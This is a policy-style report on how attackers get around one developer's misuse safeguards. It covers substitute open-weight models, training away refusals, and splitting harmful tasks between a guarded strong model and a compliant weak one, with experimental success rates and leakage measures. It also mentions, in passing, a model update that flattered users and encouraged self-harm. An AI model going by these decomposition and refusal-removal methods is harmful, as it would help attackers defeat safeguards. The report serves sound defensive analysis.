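# Undefended Substitutes and Combined Models as Limits on One Developer's Misuse Safeguards

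## What one developer's safeguards cover

Large language models are computer programs that answer written requests with text, computer code or other output. The companies that build the most capable ones mostly keep them on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Some customers want help with fraud, hacking or worse, so developers add safeguards, which are measures that keep a model from contributing to harm. In this report, a guarded model is one whose developer refuses, filters or monitors harmful requests. Safeguards matter more as models become more capable. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections around a new model because their pre-release tests could not rule out that it might help someone make a biological weapon, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The report is a scientific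 assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit of governments.

### The layers

Developers stack several safeguards so that a request which slips past one may still run into another. Engineers call this defence-in-depth.

Refusal training happens while the developer is building the model. Human raters score the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also write attacks and train the model to withstand them. All of this training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output for a given input, so copying the weights also copies the tendency to refuse.

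Classifiers are separate programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. An input classifier checks the request before the model handles it, an output classifier checks the answer before the user receives it, and either can stop the exchange. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the later full edition of the safety report, rate such filters as very effective against misuse, though the filters need extra computing power and some attacks still get through.

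Account monitoring works over a longer period. The provider searches usage records for signs of malicious intent and can ban the people responsible. Some misuse is hard to spot this way, and the 2026 report warns that enforcement can shut out people doing legitimate safety research.

The usual way to attack these safeguards is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model produce content it should refuse. Jailbreaks and related attacks still work fairly often. In figures that developers published for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, skilled attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time, and the rate was falling slowly. Those models are now old, and a better-defended model might resist attacks much better. The rest of this report covers routes to misuse that would work even if the defence against jailbreaks were perfect, because they don't involve attacking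 the safeguards.

### Where the layers stop

A developer's classifiers and account monitoring can act only on traffic that passes through its own service. If a user takes a request to another company, the first developer cannot filter it or close the account that sent it. Refusal training is part of the model itself, so it can also work outside that service, but it affects only that developer's model.

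Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or alter them outside the developer's control. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note that people can run such a model on a personal computer, on rented cloud machines or through a hosting company, and that the developer does not observe the use by default in any of these cases. A hosting company at least knows which models its customers run, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with it, but a private machine has no such intermediary. The developer of a closed model, whose weights stay private, can in theory restrict or block access when it discovers abuse. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, and limits on who may download them are hard to enforce. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as an example of this difficulty.

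An open-weight model may refuse harmful requests at release, but its users can train the refusals away. They can also reverse "unlearning", a technique by which developers try to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model. The 2025 update describes research in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples was enough to do this. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data seems to hold up better. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 report, say it is ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. It is the only safeguard that still provides much protection after a developer releases the weights, and it helps only where the developer chose to apply it.

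### Uplift and marginal risk

Whether any of this matters depends on how much a model adds to what an attacker could do anyway. Two measures of this are common in the literature, and people often treat them as the same.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a given model than without it. Researchers estimate it by giving one group of people the model and another group only a baseline, such as ordinary internet access, and comparing the groups' performance on the same task. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing open-weight models by their marginal risk relative to closed models and older technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, disinformation and scams, and found that past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk in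 most of them.

Measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 novices in 100 complete some harmful task with web search alone, 30 complete it with an open-weight model, and 33 complete it with a new guarded model whose safeguards have failed. The new model's uplift is 23 people in 100 compared with web search, but only 3 compared with everything already available. A developer could argue from the second figure that its safeguards hardly matter. But as the 2026 report observes, a series of releases can each pass the marginal test while total risk rises substantially. Both figures also leave out what novices might do with the two models together, and well over 33 in 100 might then complete the task.

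### Willing or able

Developers rely on strong safeguards for frontier models, the most capable ones of their day. Weaker models often have light safeguards, or safeguards that users have removed. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) explains that each release then looks safe by itself, because the models capable of complicated harm refuse to do it and those that would comply are not capable enough.

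| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies with harmful requests** | Open-weight model without refusals: tries the task and often fails | The combination developers try to keep out of attackers' hands |
| **Refuses harmful requests** | Little use to an attacker | Guarded frontier model: could do the task but declines |

The table simplifies greatly. A model too weak to write sophisticated malware may be strong enough to write a fraudulent email, so the same model belongs in different columns for different tasks. Which models belong in each column also changes over time, and by the 2026 report's estimate the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Still, the table shows that an attacker lacks the combination he needs, which is ability and compliance at once. He can get both in three ways without a jailbreak.

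A misuser can avoid one developer's safeguards by using a substitute, which is any other model or tool that will do the job. He can also split the work, giving the guarded model only the difficult parts that look harmless and a weaker model the rest. Or he can train a weaker model on the guarded model's harmless answers, which makes it more capable but no less compliant.

In all three cases, the guarded model may behave as its developer intended. This could make one developer's safeguards pointless, or it could limit their use to the steps that an attacker cannot complete with substitutes alone.

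### From judging outputs to counting leaks

Before the current generation of models, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) questioned in *LLM Censorship* whether a developer could ever guarantee safety by inspecting a model's inputs and outputs. They define censorship as a rule that passes text in a permitted set and replaces any other text with something permitted, such as an apology. They then attack this rule in three ways.

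Rice's theorem, a classical result in the theory of computation, establishes that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. No filter can therefore sort all programs correctly into malicious and benign. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but the long struggle to detect viruses suggests that the problem is hard in practice too.

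The next argument is that users can disguise forbidden outputs. Suppose a filter permits some outputs and forbids others, and a user can tell the model to encode its answer with a reversible code before printing it. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it. The filter's operator does not know which code the user has, so any permitted text might be a forbidden one in disguise, and a filter that must also catch disguised content has to permit everything or nothing. The proof assumes a model that applies arbitrary codes accurately, which the authors admit models of 2023 often could not do. It also shows only that a selective filter cannot guarantee protection. A filter that fails against an ideal opponent may still stop most real ones, and the proof does not establish how many.

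In a "mosaic prompt" attack, the user asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and then combines them, so no request needs to be disguised. Many of the functions in a piece of ransomware, for example, are ordinary code that honest programmers also use. The forbidden result can be written as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where the *e*'s are permitted pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. A filter that checks one conversation at a time checks each *e* but never *S*. The idea has been traced to Isaac Asimov, in whose fiction several robots, each forbidden to hurt people, perform seemingly innocent acts that together poison a man.

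Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know *S* and which pieces to ask for. In their example, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet does not help someone who does not already know what to spell. This restriction is serious, and probably the most important point in the paper for anyone defending safeguards, because splitting up a task is easy for an expert but may be impossible for the novices whom safeguards most need to stop. Glukhov and colleagues add that an attacker could sometimes get the structure from the model as well.

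They left aside "global" methods, which pool many of a user's inputs and outputs, though they expected mosaic attacks to be a problem for those too. They recommended borrowing from computer security, where access controls and user monitoring help contain problems that nobody can solve outright, instead of treating censorship as a machine-learning problem that a perfect classifier could solve. *Position* (2024), the version of the paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, presents the same results and adds a first attempt at "syntactic" rules, which judge a text's form and ignore its meaning. Such rules can carry guarantees, but the strictest form described in the 2023 paper reduces the model to a large lookup table of approved exchanges.

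None of this measured anything. In July 2024 Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, supplied a way to do so, which starts from two kinds of adversary. A "security adversary" wins when the model produces a forbidden output, which is how most tests of jailbreaks keep score. An "inferential adversary" wins by learning something, whatever the outputs look like. To score the second kind, the authors compare how much probability an attacker's own model gives to the correct answer of a dangerous question before and after it has questioned the guarded model:

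leakage = *p*(after) × log [ *p*(after) / *p*(before) ]

The logarithm measures the gain over the attacker's starting point, so the score measures marginal risk for a single question. The factor in front gives little weight to gains that leave the attacker ignorant. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores about 2 and the second about 0.02.

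The experiment used multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, keeping only those that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. The same classifier then screened all inputs to and outputs from the guarded model. The attacker, a small open-weight model, broke each question into innocuous sub-questions, put them to the larger guarded model and combined the replies, usually within six exchanges. The experiment compared this approach with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for splitting questions and 0.43 for PAIR. With a Llama model of similar size, it was 0.59 and 0.28. Splitting also set off the classifier less often. With the Llama attacker on biology, it triggered 0.03 flags per attack, compared with 0.13 for PAIR.

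All the comparisons between the methods reached statistical significance except Mistral's on chemistry, making three of four. The design somewhat favours splitting, because the jailbreak had to extract an answer to a question the classifier was already known to catch, which the authors suggest as an explanation. The experiment also measured confidence in multiple-choice answers, which is very different from completing a project. The result does establish that a filtered model that refuses forbidden questions can increase a weaker model's knowledge of a forbidden subject without giving a single forbidden answer.

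Glukhov and colleagues define a defence that caps the expected leakage. One way to build it is to return blank answers at random, more often where the worst-case leak is larger. They prove that any defence with such a cap makes the model less useful. This affects honest users too, since they ask many of the same harmless questions as attackers.

In the 2023 attack, every piece came from the guarded model, so each one had to look innocent. A month before the leakage paper, Jones and colleagues removed that restriction by giving the attacker a second, weaker model for the pieces that are malicious but easy. The guarded model's developer never sees those pieces.

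## Using an undefended model instead

Combining two models takes some skill, and an attacker often doesn't need to do it. If a single model can do the whole task and refuses none of it, the attacker can use that model alone, and the developer of the safeguarded model sees none of the misuse.

### When a substitute is good enough

An attacker can use an undefended model instead whenever that model can do the task, even if it is far weaker than the best one available. A developer's refusals therefore protect only against tasks that its own model can do and the available substitutes cannot.

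For some tasks that difference is small. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become in biology if retrained. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If a misuser's project depended only on that sort of knowledge, the closed model's refusals would have hindered him very little. But one test covers a small part of a biological project, and OpenAI found that models fell far short of human experts at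 other work, such as debugging laboratory protocols.

Longer tasks seem to separate the models more clearly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, has built simulated computer networks for models to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes one with about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Either way, an attacker using it would have completed only part of the attack, even on a network with no active defenders.

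### What substitution costs the attacker

An attacker who switches from the guarded model to an undefended one loses some quality but may save money. AISI's runs on that network had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

Those figures use the prices that developers advertise for their own hosted services, where a company can again monitor the attacker. To avoid that, he has to get the hardware to run the model himself, and how much he needs depends on the model's size. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, some were about 400 times larger than others.

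Small open-weight models are much less capable than the largest ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, reports scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests maintained by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed model scored 65 and the best open-weight model 47. Two smaller open-weight models, of a kind people can often run on their own machines, scored 20. So an attacker with an ordinary computer has a much worse substitute than the headline comparisons between open and closed models suggest.

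Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) infer in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in this conclusion, though the point about hardware is hard to dispute. The point about expertise is weaker because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues acknowledge, one skilled person can alter a model and share it with everyone else.

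### Releases that nobody can undo

The developer of a closed model can reverse a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI had no reliable way to recall those copies.

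The developer cannot monitor those copies either, and if it publishes input and output filters with the weights, users can leave them switched off. Licence terms don't help much. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. Developers and governments argue about whether to restrict such releases in large part because a release cannot be undone.

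Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals. To test how widely this holds, a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, built TamperBench, an open-source tool that simulates a variety of attacks on a model in a standard way. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that the team could tamper with all 21 models it tested, which were among the most popular open-weight language models, despite their built-in safeguards. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that current defences do not appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe when people choose to modify it.

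A result of 21 out of 21 is good evidence that an attacker can get almost any open-weight model to comply. Casper and colleagues go further and say that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make the work onerous. People have already released thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

In some cases an attacker has no safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, from August 2026, describes tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Attackers can therefore easily find a model that complies, and are limited by what that model can do.

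### How far behind the substitutes are

The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models on a given measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Recent estimates are mostly shorter, though they vary with the measure and the counting method.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed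 one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a lenient test, and requiring the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher increased the lag from four months to six.

In July 2026, AISI put the lag behind closed models in hacking at 4 to 7 months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, on which GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI also warned that these results don't support inferences about abilities other than hacking.

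Newer figures don't show a steady trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that the leading open-weight model trailed by 6 to 7 months on hacking. On a September test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a third method to measure general ability in December, counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December, and several other flagship releases since 2024 fell between two and six months.

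Raschka's counts are probably the least suitable for judging safeguards, because they measure the lag at release, which is the shortest wait that a new model brings. Closed models had some abilities well before they reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score. The public waited more than 64 days for any of those abilities that no earlier open-weight model had matched.

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is, because a model a few months behind can be far less capable if the frontier has just jumped. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI cautioned that its 4-to-7-month figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*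 (2026) placed Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking work. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. It had judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

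Benchmarks probably understate the lag an attacker would meet in practice. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than comparisons of released models show. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, though by Raschka's count it was only 130 days behind at release. But they think the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay closed developers for.

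However, open-weight models may be more useful to attackers than tests suggest. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined attacker could spend weeks tuning a model and building tools around it, and may also tolerate failure better than a paying customer. If a model succeeds one time in ten, and a failed attempt costs a dollar and alerts nobody, ten attempts are acceptable to the attacker, even though the same model would be useless to a business that needs the right answer the first time.

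Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the lag could grow to as much as nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, as American chip restrictions tighten and closed developers get better at preventing rivals from training on their models' answers. This is a press forecast, and a few weeks later Raschka's count put the best Chinese model three months behind. Three to nine months seems a sensible range for a developer planning its safeguards, with the higher figures more likely for long and difficult tasks.

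### What refusal buys

Suppose a guarded model is the first to have some dangerous ability, and the first open-weight model with that ability appears *L* months later. Attackers would have the ability immediately if the guarded model refused nothing, and after *L* months if it refused perfectly, so refusal delays general access by at most *L* months. The delay will be shorter if someone finds a jailbreak or another way to get the ability before then.

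This treats all attackers as able to use the open-weight model on the day it appears, which the cost of hardware makes unrealistic. Let *f* be the share of attackers who can run a large model, and let *K* be the number of months before the ability reaches models that run on an ordinary computer. The average delay is then

average delay = *f* × *L* + (1 − *f*) × *K*

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips catch up with frontier models within a year, so 12 months is a reasonable, perhaps high, value for *K*. The shares in the table below are invented, and the results are in months.

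| Lag of the best open-weight model (*L*) | 10% of attackers can run a large model | 50% can | 100% can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 11.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 11.2 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 months | 11.5 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

If few attackers can run a large model, the lag of the best open-weight models, *L*, has little effect on the average. Raising *L* from two months to seven adds half a month, because most attackers are waiting for a small model anyway. If every attacker can run a large model, the same change adds five months. Cheap hosting moves reality towards this second case, shown in the right-hand column, at least for attackers willing to use a hosting company.

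The value of the delay also grows with the number of attackers. Suppose having the ability leads each attacker to cause 0.1 more harmful incidents a month, which is his uplift. If refusal delays 1,000 attackers by an average of eight months, it prevents 1,000 × 8 × 0.1 = 800 incidents. With 20 attackers and the same delay, it prevents 16.

This arithmetic suits fraud much better than it suits weapons that could kill thousands of people, where a single success would be a disaster. The attackers who can run a large model are also likely to be better funded and more skilled. Their delay is *L*, whatever the average for everybody else, so the smallest number in each row of the table may be the relevant one for the gravest harms.

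Whether refusal prevents those incidents or only delays them depends on what happens in the meantime. Zhang proposes classifying attackers by six attributes, one of which is their time horizon. A patient group loses only time from a four-month delay, while someone acting on a grievance or against a deadline may give up. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, in which organisations with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have equally strong models without safeguards.

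For some abilities, that time has already passed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. Refusals by closed developers can no longer delay access to that ability, because an open-weight model already has it.

### Closed models as substitutes

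The substitute can also be a closed model with weak safeguards. For as long as those safeguards stay weak, it serves an attacker as well as an open-weight model does, and the attacker doesn't need the hardware to run it. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The delay is then limited to the lag of open-weight models or the time until some poorly guarded closed model gains the ability, whichever is shorter. If three companies reach a dangerous ability in months 0, 1 and 2, and the third guards it badly, the first company's refusals delay misuse by at most two months, even if open-weight models are four months behind. The first company cannot lengthen this delay by improving its own safeguards, and the closer its competitors are in ability, the less its refusals achieve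 unless they refuse too.

Unlike an open-weight release, though, a badly guarded closed model is a substitute that its developer can take away. If the third company repairs its safeguards in month 3, attackers who have not finished must wait until open-weight models catch up in month 4. The company can also search its records for attackers who used the model before the repair and close their accounts.

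## Splitting a task between a strong model and a weak one

Some tasks are too hard for every substitute an attacker can get, but he may still complete them by splitting the work between the guarded model and a weaker one that refuses nothing. Jones and colleagues described this method formally in 2024 and tested it on four kinds of misuse.

### The attacker's moves

Their threat model, a statement of what an attacker has and what counts as winning, starts with a set of models *M*. At turn *n*, the attacker uses the earlier prompts and outputs to choose a model *m*ₙ from the set and a prompt *x*ₙ, and receives the output *o*ₙ = *m*ₙ(*x*ₙ). A test *r* gives 1 if the output is what he wanted, such as working malware, and 0 if it isn't. He wins if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1 within *N* turns and fails otherwise.

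Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a given task if an attacker cannot complete the task with that model alone, which is what developers already test before a release. By this definition, two models can each be safe while the pair is not. The 2025 conference version of the paper also considers defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce malicious outputs. Jones and colleagues reject that definition because it would count a spell-checker as unsafe for correcting a threatening letter, and would count a frontier model as safe even if it greatly helps people who combine it with another model.

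The pair can do more than either model alone because many harmful tasks have a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is malicious. Suppose, with invented figures, that the strong model completes the hard part 90% of the time and always refuses the malicious part, while the weak model completes the hard part 10% of the time and the malicious part 80% of the time. If success on each part is independent, the weak model alone completes 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of tasks, the strong model alone completes none, and the two together complete 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

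Adding the strong model helps only with the hard part of the task. If the strong model does that part 90% of the time and the weak model could already do the same, combining them gains nothing. The weak model must still do the malicious part, so if that part is also difficult and the weak model succeeds at it only 5% of the time, the pair completes 4.5% of tasks.

Jones and his co-authors distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In manual splitting, a person works out in advance how to divide the task. In automated splitting, the weak model proposes harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model consults those solutions when it attempts the original. This eases a restriction that Glukhov and colleagues had acknowledged, that the attacker must know which pieces to ask for. But the strong model's solutions are only analogous to what the attacker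 needs, so they probably help less than a finished piece of the task itself.

### Four experiments from 2024

The manual experiments covered two tasks, writing software with deliberate security flaws and generating explicit images. For the software, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, write 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced class, each with three possible security flaws. In each of the 300 resulting cases, the attacker wanted a working program that contained the flaw. The strong model wrote an ordinary program, and a weak open-weight model altered it to add the flaw. For the images, the attacker wanted realistic nude pictures of adults in described scenes. The strong model was OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and the weak one was Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open-weight image generator.

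The automated experiments covered hacking scripts and political manipulation. Claude 3 Opus also wrote the 130 scripting tasks. In the manipulation experiment, the attacker wanted social media posts that would make a particular user think worse of a particular politician. GPT-4 simulated the users, based on old posts by accounts that belonged to a Russian disinformation operation.

Each experiment had two baselines. In the single-shot baseline, one model received the whole task in one request. In the single-model decomposition baseline, the attacker split the task as he would for a pair of models, but one model did every part. The table gives success rates in percent for selected pairs. The "strong model alone" column shows the single-shot baseline.

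| Task | Weak model + strong model | Weak model, one request | Weak model, split task | Strong model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed software | Llama 2 70B + Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed software | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion + DALL-E 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion + DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
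| Images, yoga poses | Stable Diffusion + DALL-E 3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 54.0 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B + Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Manipulation, one simulated user | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Manipulation, two simulated users | Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

The pair did better than either model in every row, but by very different amounts. With Meta's Llama 2 70B, the success rate for flawed software rose from about 10 in 300 to 128 in 300. For scripting, successes rose from 14 to 28 out of 130, but these numbers are so small that chance could account for a good part of the increase. As expected, the strong model's solutions to similar tasks seem to have helped less than a finished program did.

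### Splitting alone or combining

The single-model decomposition baseline tests whether an attacker gets the same results by splitting a task and giving every part to one model. If so, the second model would be irrelevant, and the experiments would show only that smaller requests are easier.

When asked for flawed software in a single request, Llama 2 70B refused 46% of the time. When the attacker split the task and gave Llama all the parts, it refused only 3% of the time but succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so by then the main limit was its ability rather than its refusals. When Claude 3 Opus supplied the ordinary program, Llama's refusal rate barely changed, but its success rate rose to 42.7%. Almost all of that rise must come from the better program.

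For manipulation of one simulated user, most of the gain came from splitting the task. Splitting alone took Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, from 47.3% to 68.0%. Adding Claude 3 Opus raised this to 71.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence that the strong model helped is more convincing with two users at once, where it added a little over eight points. Jones and colleagues suggest that combining models matters more for harder tasks, though this is one comparison on simulated people.

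Splitting a task can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Mistral 7B wrote flawed software more often from a single request than from a split one, and Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the same company, shows the same pattern on both coding tasks. Even in legitimate uses, handing work from one step to the next loses information and introduces errors. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) put the loss at up to 40 percentage points of accuracy, and found that models from 2026 lost about 11 points less than three of their predecessors. If that holds for harmful tasks as well, attackers now lose less accuracy by splitting tasks than they did in 2024.

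Splitting the requests made one guarded model refuse less often, even without a second model. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of its family, refused 85% of the hacking requests when they were whole and 55% when the attacker split them, and its success rate rose from 3.8% to 10.8%. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet still refused nearly all of them.

The baseline was the weak model working alone, so the results don't establish that the attacker needed a guarded frontier model. In the software experiment, Llama 2 70B reached 39.0% with programs from Claude 3 Haiku and 42.7% with programs from the much stronger Opus. An attacker might have done as well with a program from any competent source, including a public code library or a human programmer. Jones and colleagues did not test those sources, and the gain over everything else an attacker could use may be much smaller than the gain they measured.

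### Whether stronger models make it worse

Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises with the strength of both models, and that misuse by combining models will therefore grow. Their data broadly support this. Four of the five weak models wrote flawed software most successfully when paired with Opus, the strongest partner available. Mixtral did better than Mistral 7B on hacking scripts, both alone and with each Claude model.

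The pattern is loose, however. Replacing Haiku with Opus changed the rate for flawed software by between −1 and +8 points, depending on the weak model, and none of the five changes was much larger than the uncertainty. On its own, Mixtral did slightly better than Mistral 7B, but with a strong partner it did much worse, at 31.3% against 49.7%. Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B because it refused over 80% of requests even in combination. A weak model that refuses is as useless to an attacker as one that can't do the work, although the attacker can often train the refusals away.

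The experiments took place in April and May 2024, and all of these models have long been superseded. Models that anyone can now download are far better than Claude 3 Opus was, so the percentages are a poor guide to present risk. But the method depends only on a difference in ability between a model that refuses and one that complies, and that difference remains because open-weight models still trail closed ones by some months.

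More recent work shows that guarded models still do the pieces of tasks they would refuse whole. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested seven agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software and online services. Six of them refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the harmful tasks when given them whole. When the same tasks arrived as a series of harmless-looking steps, all seven refused far less and succeeded more often, and most of the remaining failures came from operating the services incorrectly. A weak model with no safeguards could not complete the whole tasks. One agent received all the steps in each case, so the study tested splitting a task rather than combining models, but it confirms that someone who divides the work can use the guarded model's ability.

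### A benchmark of refused questions

A test can measure what an attacker gains from a guarded model only if it uses questions that the guarded model refuses and the weak model can't answer. The 2024 experiments did not always meet this condition. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strong models released soon afterwards, do not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published. Strong models will also answer the questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that Glukhov and colleagues used, unless a separate filter intervenes.

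A later benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD, revised in 2026), imposes the condition directly. It includes a question only if strong models can find the correct answer, guarded frontier models consistently refuse it, and a weak open-weight model does no better on it than guessing. The weak model was Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba. To check the answers, the designers could use "helpful-only" models, versions without refusal training that developers keep for testing.

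Only 50 of 7,500 candidate questions were kept. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the first 3,000, in biology, and 15 passed. The designers then listed ten plausibly harmful topics that those 15 had missed and generated 2,000 more candidates, of which 26 passed. They generated another 2,500, and 16 passed. From the 57 that passed, they dropped the seven that most resembled others. They had also tried difficult academic questions and the standard requests that researchers use to test jailbreaks, but none qualified.

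That yield of under 1% suggests that such questions are hard to find. Most candidates were either easy enough for a small model or harmless enough that a guarded one would answer them. But the yield depends on how GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, so it isn't an estimate of how much dangerous knowledge only guarded models have.

The attack on BSD is an automated split, much like the one that Glukhov and colleagues used. The weak model breaks up each question and picks one of its four options with the help of the guarded model's answers. The designers measure uplift as the gain in the weak model's accuracy:

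uplift = accuracy(weak model with strong model) − accuracy(weak model alone)

They gave every attack, including several published jailbreaks, about the same budget of 12 calls to the guarded model.

OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the 50 biology questions correctly when the attacker asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak in the comparison raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition to 50.6%.

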